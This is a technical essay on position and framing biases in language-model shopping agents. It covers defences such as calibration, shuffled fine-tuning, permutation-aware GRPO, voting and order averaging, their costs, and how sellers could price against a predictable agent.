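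The bias can take another form on long lists. On short lists, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues traced most of the bias to the letters in front of the options. Removing the letters cut GPT-3.5's bias measure on general knowledge from 5.5 to 1.0, while assigning them to positions at random only lowered it to 5.1. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 options and found that they mostly chose early ones, even when the numbering ran backwards, so position mattered more than the label. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose almost nothing beyond the first 100 entries when it saw the whole list of candidate materials, but the bias was much weaker in small batches. An estimate from short lists with letters is therefore a poor guide to long lists with numbers.

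Dividing by a very small prior is also dangerous, because an error of a tenth of a percentage point can change which offer the agent buys. In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), a model choosing among 15 job candidates had a slot prior of 47% for the letter A and 0.04% for I, the ninth letter. If a model with those priors gives A 90% and I 0.1%, dividing yields 1.9 for A and 2.5 for I, so the correction picks I. Splitting a long list into batches, or cutting it to a shortlist first, avoids such tiny priors.

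A model update can also make the estimate out of date, as the reversal in Gemini 2.5 Flash's preferred row suggests. The new version's bias can't be inferred from the old estimate or from related models. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found no consistent pattern even among models of different sizes trained on the same data. One check is to give the live model two identical listings 100 times a day, for a little over $2, and count how often it picks the first. The standard error is at most five percentage points, so a large change would show up at once. The check could still miss a change that appears only when the listings differ.

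### Training the model to ignore order

A builder who can retrain the model can try to remove the bias itself, so that each purchase still takes one call but needs no correction. The simplest way is to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task) and shuffle the options each time an example comes up.

*Maya a1* tests this on Laya, a small decision model with 421 million parameters. Fine-tuning on 2,818 examples took about five minutes on one consumer graphics card. The first test then measured how many of 951 questions had an answer that changed at least once when each was presented in several orders. A second test used 12 options with identical descriptions and compared the probabilities of the most and least favoured slots.

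| Version of Laya | Questions where the answer changed | Most favoured slot compared with least, identical options |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 4.9 times |
| Fine-tuned, fixed order | 11.4% | 1.4 times |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled options | 7.2% | 2.2 times |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled options processed separately | 0.5% | 1.2 times |

Most of the improvement, 14.4 points of the 18.6-point fall, came from training on the examples, presumably because the model learned to rely more on what the options contained. Shuffling accounts for the other 4.2 points, but that figure is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, the results ranged from 7.2% to 9.6% with shuffling and from 8.6% to 13.8% without it. The same language model wrote the training and test questions, which may also make the fine-tuned versions look better than they are.

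The result with identical options is more worrying for shopping, because slot bias matters most when offers are nearly tied. The shuffled version changed its answers less often on ordinary questions, but it still favoured one slot by a factor of 2.2 when the options were identical. Only the last version came close to removing the bias in both tests. It keeps each option from influencing how the model reads the others, much like the design Liu and colleagues tested.

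Zheng, Yuan and colleagues instead built order into the reward. They started from GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method in which a model answers the same prompt several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO can't correct a model that always picks the first slot. Such a model's answers to a prompt are all right if the right option comes first and all wrong if it comes second, so none scores above the average and the model learns nothing.

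Permutation-aware GRPO puts the answers from different orders into one group. Pairs appear in both orders. Questions with four options appear in the four cyclic shifts and one reversed order, which breaks up the sequence of neighbours. Each answer gains 1 point if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, and it gains or loses another point for consistency. With pairs, an answer is consistent if the corresponding answer under the other order has the same choice. With four options, it is consistent if it matches the most common choice in the group, and if there is a tie for most common, every answer loses the point. There are also smaller rewards for length and format.

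If a model always picks the first of two options, as in the earlier example, its answers score 1 − 1 = 0 when the right option comes first and −1 − 1 = −2 when the wrong one does. The group's average is −1, so training strengthens the right choice, which scores above average, and weakens the wrong choice, which scores below it. Ordinary GRPO could not do this.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues trained three open models on human comparisons of chatbot answers and on general-knowledge questions. The table shows how often each model picked the same answer whichever order the two answers appeared in on MT-Bench, a test of judging chatbot answers.

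| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Permutation-aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2% | 80.6% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 82.5% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4% | 90.6% | 91.6% |

As with Laya, ordinary training on the task produced most of the improvement, and the new reward added between 1 and 7.4 points here. On the harder JudgeBench, even the largest model changed its choice on a quarter of the pairs after permutation-aware training.

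The invariance these models learned is also narrow. During training, the letters stayed in place while the answers moved, so an answer's letter and position always changed together. On another judging test, PreferenceBench, the trained Llama model was consistent on 87.2% of pairs when both changed, 66.9% when only the position changed, and 62.8% when only the letters changed. A product usually keeps its name or number when the platform reorders the page, so the figure for position alone may be more relevant. The builder should train and test with listings in exactly the form the live agent will see.

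Computing the reward also requires a right answer, and a choice between two good pairs of headphones often has none. Rewarding consistency alone would not teach the model to choose well. The builder could train on pairs where one offer is better on every field, but slot bias does the least harm on those pairs, and an agent trained only on them may still favour a slot when the offers are close.

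## Voting over repeated answers

A builder whose model returns only text can't divide out a slot prior, but can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. This is called *voting* or *self-consistency*, and it makes an agent's answers to the same prompt more consistent. It doesn't make the agent ignore framing, and if two frames favour different offers, voting makes the agent's choices differ more often between them.

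### How self-consistency works

The method comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. A program has the model reason its way to an answer 40 times, with random sampling, then picks the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. On school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an early Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Usually 5 or 10 samples gave most of the gain.

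Voting also did at least as well as every other method that *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested with the same number of tokens, on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When the model itself picked the best of eight answers, it was 5 to 17 percentage points less accurate than a vote over the same eight.

A maths problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so mistaken chains of reasoning tend to agree on an answer less often than sound ones. When there are only two or three offers to choose from, mistaken chains are more likely to pick the same one, and the way the offers are presented can push many chains toward the same choice.

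Voting also needs answers that vary. If an agent answers without reasoning, a large vote just finds the most probable offer, which one call at temperature zero would also return. Strong reasoning models may vary too little as well. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) put 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test to eight reasoning models, five times each. The six larger models gave five identical answers on 89% to 95% of questions and, when wrong, were usually wrong all five times. Voting improved their accuracy by less than two points.

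### What repetition removes

Suppose an agent is choosing between offers X and Y. X's lead in a single answer has three parts:

lead = v + b(f) + ε.

Here v is the lead X deserves on content, b(f) is what frame f adds or subtracts, and ε is random noise with mean zero. Over n answers to the same prompt, the average lead is v + b(f) plus the average of n noise terms, which has variance σ²/n if the terms are independent with variance σ². Repetition therefore shrinks the noise but does not change b(f), which is the same in every answer.

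Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, apply the same split to robot controllers. In simulation, they tested OpenVLA, a controller trained on one fixed instruction per task. It succeeded in 85.6% of trials with the training instruction and 47.6% with a reworded one. They then had it sample four actions at each step under the reworded instruction and carry out the one closest to the other three. This is equivalent to voting when the outputs are continuous movements. Success rose to 58.0%, recovering about 10 of the 38 points lost to the rewording.

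The 7.1% noise floor that Zhang and colleagues measured puts a rough limit on how much voting could help with advice under gain and loss wordings. At that level, a vote of three would change only about 3.6% of single answers. Even if every change removed a disagreement between the two wordings, the share of recommendations that change with the wording would fall only from 34% to about 27%.

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, concludes that repeating a query averages out sampling randomness, but that measuring the effect of phrasing requires varying the prompt.

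### How a vote can enlarge a framing effect

If an agent picks X with probability p in each call, independently, a vote of n calls (n odd) picks X with probability

V(p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where k runs over every number of votes above n/2 and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k calls out of n. The table shows the gap between two frames, in percentage points.

| Share of calls that pick X under each frame | Gap with one call | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 |
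|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 20 | 37 | 69 |
| 90% and 70% | 20 | 15 | 2 |

In the first row, a vote over 25 answers results in X 85% of the time under one frame and 15% under the other. In the second row, it results in X at least 98% of the time under both frames. As the number of answers grows, the gap between frames approaches 100 percentage points in the first row and zero in the second.

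Voting therefore helps when all the frames agree on the favourite and harms when they don't. They agree if the favourite's lead on content is larger than anything a frame can subtract. The strength of the framing effect alone doesn't determine whether voting helps. At a temperature of 1, the first row corresponds to no lead on content and a frame that adds or subtracts 0.41 in the model's scores. The second row corresponds to a lead of 1.52 for X on content and a frame that adds or subtracts 0.67. Voting nearly eliminates the second framing effect, even though it is stronger.

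Voting over a practical number of answers may also fail to help when both frames favour the same option but one does so only narrowly. If the agent picks X 60% of the time under one frame and 52% under the other, a majority vote over 25 answers widens the gap from 8 percentage points to about 27. The vote needs more than a thousand answers to bring the gap back below 8 points.

Sellers gain most from this when offers are close. If GPT-4o's 72% preference for the "keep" wording held for every pair of products, a majority vote over five answers would raise it to 86%.

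In the 60% and 40% case, a vote of 25 lowers the noise floor from 48% to 26% but raises the flip rate from 52% to 74%. A tester who only repeats prompts would see the first change, miss the second, and conclude that the vote was an improvement. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found a similar problem in tests of four models with seven equivalent wordings per question. Answers differed more between wordings than between repeats, so repeating one prompt overstated how reliable the models would be for users who rephrase.

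### Voting on hard questions

The same arithmetic applies to right and wrong answers. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had each of two small models answer 198 graduate-level, four-option science questions 64 times. For each question, the study compared the accuracy of a single answer with that of a vote over all 64. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

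Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Accuracy on a few questions rose by as much as 66 or 70 points, while the largest drops were 47 and 46 points. When a model's most common answer is wrong, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

The headline percentages are less surprising than they seem, because if a model is right about a third of the time, its most common answer will be wrong on most questions. Tiny and large losses are also counted equally. Llama scored barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. The result is a reason for caution about voting on questions that a model finds hard, but it doesn't show that voting is harmful in general.

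Agreement between the answers was a poor guide to when a vote could be trusted. On the questions where at least three quarters of Qwen's answers agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama, it was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than on the questions where its answers agreed least. Bahuguna also tried a rule that accepted the most common answer if it made up at least 75% of the first eight, and otherwise took a vote over all 64. This rule used about a third fewer answers than always taking 64 but was no more accurate.

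Wang and colleagues had found the opposite on school maths, where high agreement went with high accuracy. The difference is probably due to the difficulty of the questions, since agreement indicates accuracy only if the model's most common answer tends to be right. A shopping agent has the same problem when framing determines its most common choice, because persuasive wording can make the votes nearly unanimous.

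### Averaging forecasts that don't fit together

Repeating a question works somewhat better when the answers are numbers and the program averages them, because averaging leaves a framing effect at its original size, whereas a vote can enlarge it. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested repeated averaging on forecasts of stock returns.

One measure of how badly a set of forecasts fits together is the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. In one example, a model gave a 40.00% chance that the next day's return would be between −1 and 0 (in standard deviations), 38.33% that it would be between 0 and 1, and 81.67% that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but fall short by 3.34 percentage points.

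Suppose a bettor can buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens, at the price the model's probability implies. The bettor buys the two narrow tickets for a total of $78.33 and sells the wide one for $81.67. If the return is between −1 and 1, one of the narrow tickets pays $100, which covers the $100 the bettor owes on the wide one. Otherwise no ticket pays. Either way the bettor keeps about $3.34 on $300 of bets, or 1.1%.

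In general, let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if not, and let bᵢ be the stake on event i, negative for a bet against it. The guaranteed profit is

max over b of [ min over j of Σ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ],

with the sizes of the stakes adding up to at most 1. The bettor chooses the stakes that do best in their worst outcome. The profit is zero exactly when the forecasts are consistent with each other, so nobody has to wait for the real outcome. It says nothing about accuracy, and nobody could actually trade at these prices.

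Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 events for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, with each event in a separate session. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the stakes for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, and 20% for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model.

Averaging several forecasts of an event before looking for bets can't increase this measure, since the profit from the average forecasts is never more than the average of the separate profits. For GPT-OSS-120B, averaging up to five forecasts of every event reduced the profit only modestly, because the model had given the same answer all five times in 95% of cases and there was little randomness to remove.

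Irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a mention that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes significantly increased the guaranteed profit, in the worst case about tenfold. The largest increases came from an expression of optimism and an uninformed guess of around 70%, either of which a forecaster might take as weak evidence. The remark about coffee provides no evidence, yet it could change how well the answers fitted together, even though answers to the same prompt were almost perfectly repeatable.

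Putting all 14 events in one prompt helped GPT-OSS-120B far more than repeating the question did. It cut the guaranteed profit almost to zero.

### Varying the frame between votes

The program can fix this by varying the frame between calls, as order averaging varies the order. If it uses each frame in a stated set equally often, X's expected share of the votes is its average share over the set, whichever frame the seller or platform used. The program must be able to produce the whole set from any frame in it. Each call still samples the agent's reasoning at random, so 12 calls in each of two frames can replace 24 repeats of one prompt, with no extra calls.

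Both kinds of variety are worth keeping. Wang and colleagues tested LaMDA-137B, another early Google model, on school maths. Voting over 40 orders of the examples in the prompt, without random sampling, raised accuracy from 17.1% to 19.2%. Voting over 40 random samples from one prompt raised it to 27.7%.

If the agent picks X 90% of the time in one frame and 70% in the other, X averages 80% and will almost always win a large vote. If the rates are 60% and 40%, X averages 50%. The framing effect is gone, but each offer is equally likely to win because the agent doesn't favor either one on content. A near-even result means that the agent has no preference strong enough to survive a change of frame. It should then apply a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the cheaper offer, or ask the customer.

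The program needs a threshold for calling a vote near-even. If it acts only when one offer gets at least 18 of 25 votes, it will act on an evenly matched pair about 4% of the time by chance, and it will choose an offer that averages 80% of the votes about 89% of the time.

Comparing the votes under each frame could in principle show whether the agent is indifferent or is following the frame. But with 12 votes per frame, the standard error of the difference is about 20 percentage points, as large as the framing effect in this example. The builder has to run larger tests beforehand to tell the two apart.

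Varying how an offer is presented cancels only effects that push the choice in different directions. When Li and colleagues had OpenVLA take the most central action across three rewordings of an instruction, its success rate was 53.2%, not clearly better than the 47.6% with one rewording. All three rewordings differed from the instruction it had been trained on, so they shared a disadvantage. Similarly, if five rewritings of a sales pitch all exaggerate the same thing, voting over them will not remove the effect of that exaggeration.

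A program can vary the order of offers by shuffling them, but to vary the wording it has to be able to rewrite "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". A program that can extract the return rate could also put it into a standard form and query the model once, so voting across wordings makes most sense for descriptions that don't fit into a form.

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, by Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), comes closest to a direct test. They gave 20 models 1,700 exam questions, eight times in the original order and eight times in differing orders. The two versions of Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe, gave eight identical answers on about 84% of questions when the order stayed the same, but on only about 58% when it changed. One imitation of Jev never changed its answer to a repeated prompt, but reordering lost it 23% of the answers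 it had got right in the original order, so voting over repeats of the same prompt would not have helped it.

Voting over the eight orders raised Jev's accuracy by only about one point compared with a single answer, and wasn't clearly better than voting over eight repeats. For the six general language models, the gain from voting over orders ranged from 0.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol to 5.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Even when Jev chose the same option under all eight orders, it was wrong more than a third of the time.

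Song and colleagues measured accuracy on exam questions and didn't check whether the winner of a vote still depended on how the list was presented. There seems to be no published test of either kind of vote on gain and loss wordings of the same offers. The case against repeating a single prompt therefore rests on the arithmetic and on how rarely strong models change their answers when the prompt is repeated. A builder can test this by running the full vote under each wording and comparing the winners.

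## Choosing a combination of defences and counting its cost

No single defence handles every framing effect efficiently, so a builder will usually combine two or three. The sensible sequence is to rewrite the offers into a standard form, ask the agent to choose with the offers listed in several different orders, and repeat identical prompts only if the result still varies too much between runs.

Rewriting the offers comes first because every later call can use the rewritten text, and because reordering won't remove a sales pitch that appears in every order. Repeating calls with the same order comes last because a call with a new order also gives a new random answer, and it changes the offers' positions too. Repeats become necessary once every order has been used. Two offers have only two orders, so eight votes on a pair require four samples of each order.

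The number of calls to a model for one purchase is

calls = R + G × S,

where R is the number of rewriting calls, G the number of orders and S the number of samples per order. If ordinary code can read all the listings, R is zero. Suppose an agent compares eight offers, three of which come only as prose. Extracting those separately and then asking once under each of four orders takes 3 + 4 × 1 = 7 calls. Taking three samples per order raises this to 15.

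Sorting the standard form by a fixed rule already makes a single call independent of the platform's order. Trying more orders only keeps that arbitrary sorting from deciding the purchase, so the builder should judge the extra orders by how much they improve the purchases. If tests with closely matched offers show no order effect, G can stay at one.

### Money and waiting time

At the prices used earlier, running the choice in four orders costs about nine cents, of which eight pay for the 500 tokens of reasoning and answer in each call. Nine cents is negligible for $130 headphones but is 3% of the price of a $3 notebook. If the model answers in ten tokens without reasoning, four orders cost about 1.1 cents, half as much as one call with reasoning, so the number of calls is a poor guide to cost unless the calls are similar in length.

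Waiting time grows only a little with G, because the program can send all the orders at once. The customer waits for one round of rewriting and one round of choosing, whether G is two or eight. Each round lasts as long as its slowest call, though, and if one call in ten is unusually slow, 19% of rounds with two calls and 57% of rounds with eight include at least one slow call. The program shouldn't drop late answers, because a set of orders with one missing no longer puts every offer in every slot.

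Longer reasoning can't run in parallel, because each token depends on the ones before it. Raising the output from 500 to 2,000 tokens costs about as much as asking with the offers in four different orders, but the customer waits roughly four times as long.

### Stopping early when two orders agree

Many purchases don't need eight orders. The program can ask under one order and its reverse, stop if both answers name the same offer, and otherwise ask under six more orders and combine all eight answers. If the first two answers disagree with probability d, the average number of calls is

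2(1 − d) + 8d = 2 + 6d.

The larger of the two small models that Khan and colleagues tested gave different answers for an order and another from the reversed cycle about 28% of the time. At that rate, the scheme averages 3.7 calls instead of 8, but the customer waits for a second round of choosing in 28% of purchases.

The extra calls mostly go to close choices, where they can help. That model gave different answers for 70% of pairs of orders when its averaged probabilities for the two leading options were nearly equal, compared with 2% when one option was far ahead. Some of this relationship is automatic, because the averages came from the same answers. An agent that always picks the first slot will always disagree with itself, so it will be asked in all eight orders.

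Suppose an agent picks the better of two offers in 75% of its answers, whichever offer comes first. Suppose also that its answers are independent and the program breaks tied votes at random.

| Scheme | Average calls | Worse offer bought |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 25% |
| Four answers | 4 | 16% |
| Two answers, then eight if they disagree | 4.25 | 10% |
| Eight answers | 8 | 7% |

The adaptive scheme costs nearly the same as always asking four times but does clearly better. Most of its remaining mistakes happen when the first two answers agree on the worse offer by chance, which occurs 6% of the time.

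It also misses errors that don't depend on chance. If the model prefers the wrong offer in both orders, the program stops after two calls without any warning. In tests by Ok and colleagues, the wrong option that a model settled on was usually its most frequent choice already, so asking under all eight orders would probably correct few such purchases. Asking under more orders would also seldom help when a persuasive phrase has survived the rewriting, since the phrase is present in every order.

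Reversing the list can also miss an agent that always takes the middle slot. With three offers, the second stays where it was, so the agent picks the same offer both times and the program stops. With an odd number of offers, the program should reverse the list and then swap the middle offer with a neighbour, which moves every offer to a new slot. This can still miss an agent that favours both ends of the list, because reversal only exchanges the ends.

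With eight offers, the full set of orders can also balance which offers appear next to each other. The standard construction of such a set includes the reverse of every order, so the first two calls count towards the full eight.

Sometimes the agent should skip the six extra calls, which cost about 13 cents. If the two answers name offers that match on everything the customer cares about, the agent can take the cheaper one.

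### Adding a correction to two orders

If the model returns probabilities, the builder can use another inexpensive combination. The builder divides the probabilities by a measured slot prior, then combines the results from an order and its reverse. Ok and colleagues compared this combination with each method alone on open models, using exam questions with at least three options. They measured how much accuracy changed when the right answer was in the best slot instead of the worst.

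| Method | Accuracy gap between best and worst slots |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points |
| Correction with PriDe | 9.6 points |
| One order and its reverse | 8.2 points |
| Both | 5.3 points |

Using both orders removed about a third of the cases in which a model's answer changed with the order, while the correction removed almost none, although the two methods look similar in this table. The correction can therefore supplement a second order but not replace it. It needs no extra calls when the agent makes a purchase, but the builder has to pay for the test queries again whenever the model changes. It is safe only if the bias has the same direction across the agent's purchases, which was not true of the small model that Wang tested on software tools.

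### More orders or more precise numbers

A builder who runs a model on their own computer can also trade how many orders they use against *numerical precision*, the number of bits used to store each of the model's weights. Fewer bits make the model smaller and reduce the computing resources each call needs, but too few make its answers worse.

Khan and colleagues compare using more orders with using more bits per weight by counting the bytes of weights that the computer reads. With b bits per weight, plus a quarter of a bit for the scaling factors, running K orders reads K(b + 0.25)/16 times as many bytes as a single pass at 16 bits. For one order, that ratio is 0.39 at 6 bits and 0.27 at 4 bits. The table shows some of the comparisons on exam questions, with the difference in accuracy from using more orders and fewer bits.

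| More orders | One order | Cost of each | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits, two orders | 16 bits | 0.78 and 1.00 | +4.1 points | +3.2 points |
| 8 bits, two orders | 16 bits | 1.03 and 1.00 | +3.0 points | +2.8 points |
| 4 bits, two orders | 8 bits | 0.53 and 0.52 | −8.3 points | −2.1 points |
| 4 bits, four orders | 16 bits | 1.06 and 1.00 | −1.7 points | −0.7 points |

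The differences in the last row are within the margin of error, although four orders at 4 bits reduced the flip rate by 10.6 and 9.1 points. At 3 bits, extra orders did not help.

Extra orders were therefore the better use of the budget as long as the weights kept at least 6 bits. Compression to 8 bits lowered accuracy by less than one point, and compression to 6 bits did not lower it. The resulting rule is to store the weights in 6 bits and use the rest of the budget for orders, up to four. A budget of 0.78 passes is enough for two orders, 1.17 for three and 1.56 for four. Below 0.39 passes, the best choice is 4 bits and one order.

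The rule comes from tests on two very small models from one family, using a simulated version of the simplest compression method, so its thresholds will probably differ for other models. Khan and colleagues didn't measure time, and their pass counts are approximate. They left each model's vocabulary table at 16 bits, so a program that reads the whole table uses about half a pass for each 6-bit order instead of 0.39. But a computer that processes all the orders in one batch reads the weights only once, so extra orders add almost nothing to the count.

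Compression can also change which questions are sensitive to order. For the smaller model, questions that were unstable at 16 bits were only slightly more likely than others to be unstable at 4 bits (a correlation of 0.20). A builder who reserves extra orderings for certain kinds of purchase should use the compressed model to identify those kinds.

Customers of a hosted model can't choose its precision, but they can choose between a small model with many orders and a larger one with few. The same experiment suggests choosing the larger model before adding orders. At 16 bits, one order with the larger model was 12.6 points more accurate than four orders with the smaller one, even though the four orders required reading more weights in total. The smaller model's averaged answers changed less often, but that consistency is of little value if the answers are worse.

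### More reasoning in each call

Letting the model reason for longer is the simplest alternative to showing it the options in extra orders. Hanna and Feng tried both methods on four models. For the extra orders, they took a majority vote over the four cyclic shifts of the options. These are the shares of general-knowledge questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | One order | One order with reasoning | Four orders | Four orders with reasoning |
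|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 89.1% | 82.1% | 88.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 86.8% | 85.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 75.3% | 75.2% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 65.6% | 61.9% | 70.7% |

One call with reasoning did at least as well as four calls without it for every model, and four calls with reasoning did best for three of the four models. Reasoning was a less reliable defence against order effects. With reasoning, the share of questions on which GPT-4.1 mini's answer changed with the order fell from 20% to 13%, but there was no such improvement for Qwen or Llama.

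Reasoning helps more with exam questions than with choosing between similar products, so evidence from shopping matters more here. Wadi and Ma ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort. When the agents made their choice, position mattered mainly at lower effort. Higher effort also reduced the disadvantage of being in the middle of the list for every model that showed this effect. Raising the effort is therefore worth trying before adding more list orders, especially where a setting controls it and the customer can wait.

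But position also affected which listings the agents opened, and they were least likely to open those in the middle. Asking for the choice under eight orders can't help an offer the agent never opened. The program should open every listing itself, or at least pick the ones it opens at random.

### Saving on facts

Having an agent collect fewer facts is a bad way to save money. In the simulated coffee purchases that Market Business News describes, charging agents for each piece of information cut the share of sessions in which they found the lowest unit price by 60 percentage points when the goal was vague. Stating the goal precisely costs nothing and prevented most of this loss. When the goal named the lowest price per weight, the share fell only from 94% to 83%.

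With the vague goal, agents could still leave out the package weight after the researchers merged dollars and cents into a single price field. Without the weight, an agent can't tell whether a low price means cheap coffee or a small bag. Later calls won't reveal the mistake, since the agent may choose the bag with the lowest sticker price in all eight orderings. A team on a tight budget should therefore cut repeats first, then orderings, and the facts in the form last.

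Asking about each offer separately also removes the effect of order, and it takes one call per offer. Hanna and Feng had models score each answer option from 0 to 100 without seeing the others. This was more accurate than a single ordinary call in only three of eight combinations of model and test. Three of the models gave scores that were almost all multiples of five, and for Llama, the method of breaking ties decided whether 21% of the general-knowledge answers were right. Closely matched offers in a shop would probably tie even more often. Separate scoring is therefore better for shortlisting offers than for making the final choice.

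### Matching the defence to the effect

The calls in this table include the choice itself, with one sample per prompt unless it states otherwise.

| Framing effect | Cheapest adequate defence | Calls per purchase | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units, rating scales or price formats | Conversion by ordinary code | 1 | Equivalent descriptions give different forms |
| Sales language, or gain and loss wording of a fact that fits a field | Extract the fact and drop the rest | 1, plus 1 for each listing in prose | Rewordings of one offer give different values |
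| Order in a short list | Two opposed orders, then eight if they disagree | 2 or 8 | In tests, the first two orders agree but all eight favour another offer |
| Order in a long list | Score each offer alone, then compare a shortlist under several orders | 1 per offer, plus 2 to 8 | Many scores tie, or the best offer misses the shortlist |
| A steady slot bias, where the model returns probabilities | Calibration | 1, plus test queries in advance | The measured bias changes direction between kinds of purchase |
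| Position affects which listings the agent opens | The program opens every listing | 1 | The form lacks facts that the pages contain |
| Wording that fits no field | Vote across several wordings | Wordings × samples, plus rewriting | The winner still depends on the seller's original wording |
| Random variation between identical prompts | More orders, then repeats | Orders × samples | The noise floor falls but the flip rate between frames rises |

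## Whether an offline map predicts a defended agent better

The defences described so far may also help a seller who has studied copies of the agent. The argument runs in four steps:

1. Framing changes what the agent will pay, and the seller doesn't know which frame the live agent will see. Tests on a copy therefore give a range of reservation prices instead of one.
2. A defence makes the agent respond the same way in every frame, which narrows the range.
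3. The offline preference map then predicts the live agent more accurately.
4. A seller with a more accurate map can charge closer to the agent's limit.

The effect on the price follows from arithmetic. Whether a defence improves the map's predictions depends on how models behave, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### What a better map is worth

Suppose an offer is worth $100 to the buyer, and a seller with no costs and no rivals names a single price. The agent's reservation price is

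R = 100 + σZ,

where Z is a standard normal variable and σ measures how far the frame moves the limit. The agent is right on average, but some frames make it refuse a good price or accept a bad one.

The seller has learned the average and σ from copies but can't see the live frame. At price p, the agent buys with probability Φ((100 − p)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the seller's average revenue is p × Φ((100 − p)/σ). Raising the price earns more from each sale but loses some sales. Revenue is highest when

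Φ(t) = (p/σ) × φ(t), with t = (100 − p)/σ,

where φ is the normal density. The buyer's average gain is 100 − p times the chance of a sale.

| σ | Best price | Chance of a sale | Seller's average revenue | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $95.1 | 99% | $94.4 | $4.8 |
| $5 | $90.0 | 98% | $88.0 | $9.8 |
| $10 | $84.1 | 94% | $79.4 | $15.0 |
| $15 | $80.3 | 91% | $72.7 | $17.8 |
| $20 | $78.2 | 86% | $67.4 | $18.8 |
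| $30 | $77.4 | 77% | $59.9 | $17.5 |

With a deviation of 15, the seller charges about $80 to avoid losing too many sales, and the buyer keeps about $18. If a defence cuts the deviation to 2, the seller raises the price to about $95 and the buyer keeps about $5. The buyer loses $13 and the seller gains $22. The extra $9 comes from purchases that an unfavourable frame would have prevented.

A flaw in the agent can help its owner. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that systematic distortions in AI purchases can change the shape of the demand curve, and that this can benefit consumers even after subtracting the cost of the mistakes. In this example, the benefit peaks at a deviation of about 20, beyond which the lost purchases cost the buyer more than the lower price saves.

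The assumptions also favor the seller. If a rival sold the same thing for $80, this seller could not charge $95, however accurate its map was.

### When the seller chooses the frame

Suppose the seller writes the listing and has tested copies to find a wording that raises the agent's limit by $30. This seller knows the frame, so only the deviation of 2 remains. The undefended agent's limit is close to $130, and the seller's best price is about $125. A defence that cancels the wording returns the limit to $100.

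| Who sets the frame | Undefended agent | Defended agent |
|---|---|---|
| The platform, at random | Pays $80, gains $18 on average | Pays $95, gains $5 on average |
| The seller | Pays $125, loses $25 on average | Pays $95, gains $5 on average |

The defence costs the buyer $13 when the frame is random and saves $30 when the seller chooses it, so it saves the buyer money on average if sellers choose the frame in more than about 30% of purchases.

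A push of $30 is probably on the high side. The "keep" wording that Buecheler and colleagues tested offset a price premium of 22.3% over a matching rival for GPT-4o, and none for Llama-3.3-70B. The break-even share rises to 37% if the push is $22, and this benefit of the defence disappears if there is no push.

In practice, sellers usually write the text and platforms arrange the list. Stripping out sales language therefore doesn't hurt the buyer in this model, while averaging over list orders is riskier because it removes variation that the seller could not foresee. But if the platform sells its top slots, a seller can buy the position it has tested, and the buyer also needs protection from the effects of order.

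### An agent can be invariant and still hard to predict

The second step of the argument relies on the defence removing randomness, which some defences don't do. An agent that shuffles its list and asks the model once is invariant to the platform's order, but its limit still varies from one purchase to the next. If it varies by 15, the seller's best price is still $80. The agent also refuses a good offer about one time in ten, and when it has several offers to compare, it will sometimes buy a worse one. Averaging over orders gives better choices and a steadier limit, but the seller can exploit the steadier limit.

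Voting over repeated answers to one prompt can be worse than no defence. Suppose the seller's wording adds $30 to the agent's price limit and random sampling gives that limit a standard deviation of $15. The seller's best price is then about $107, and the buyer loses $7 on average. If the agent accepts a price only when most of 25 independent answers do, the standard deviation falls to about $4, but the $30 stays. The seller's best price rises to about $122, and the buyer loses $21 on average. The risk of a random rejection had kept the seller's price down, and voting removes most of that risk.

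### How much of the variation comes from framing

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024), whose current version covers recent open models, measured how much formatting alone can change the amount a model would pay to save an hour of travel. Each model answered 16 questions, each offering two flights with different fares and travel times. Mohammadi calculated this amount in dollars from the model's answer probabilities, and repeated the calculation under 64 combinations of six formatting changes. The last column gives the median when the prompt also described the traveller as price-conscious.

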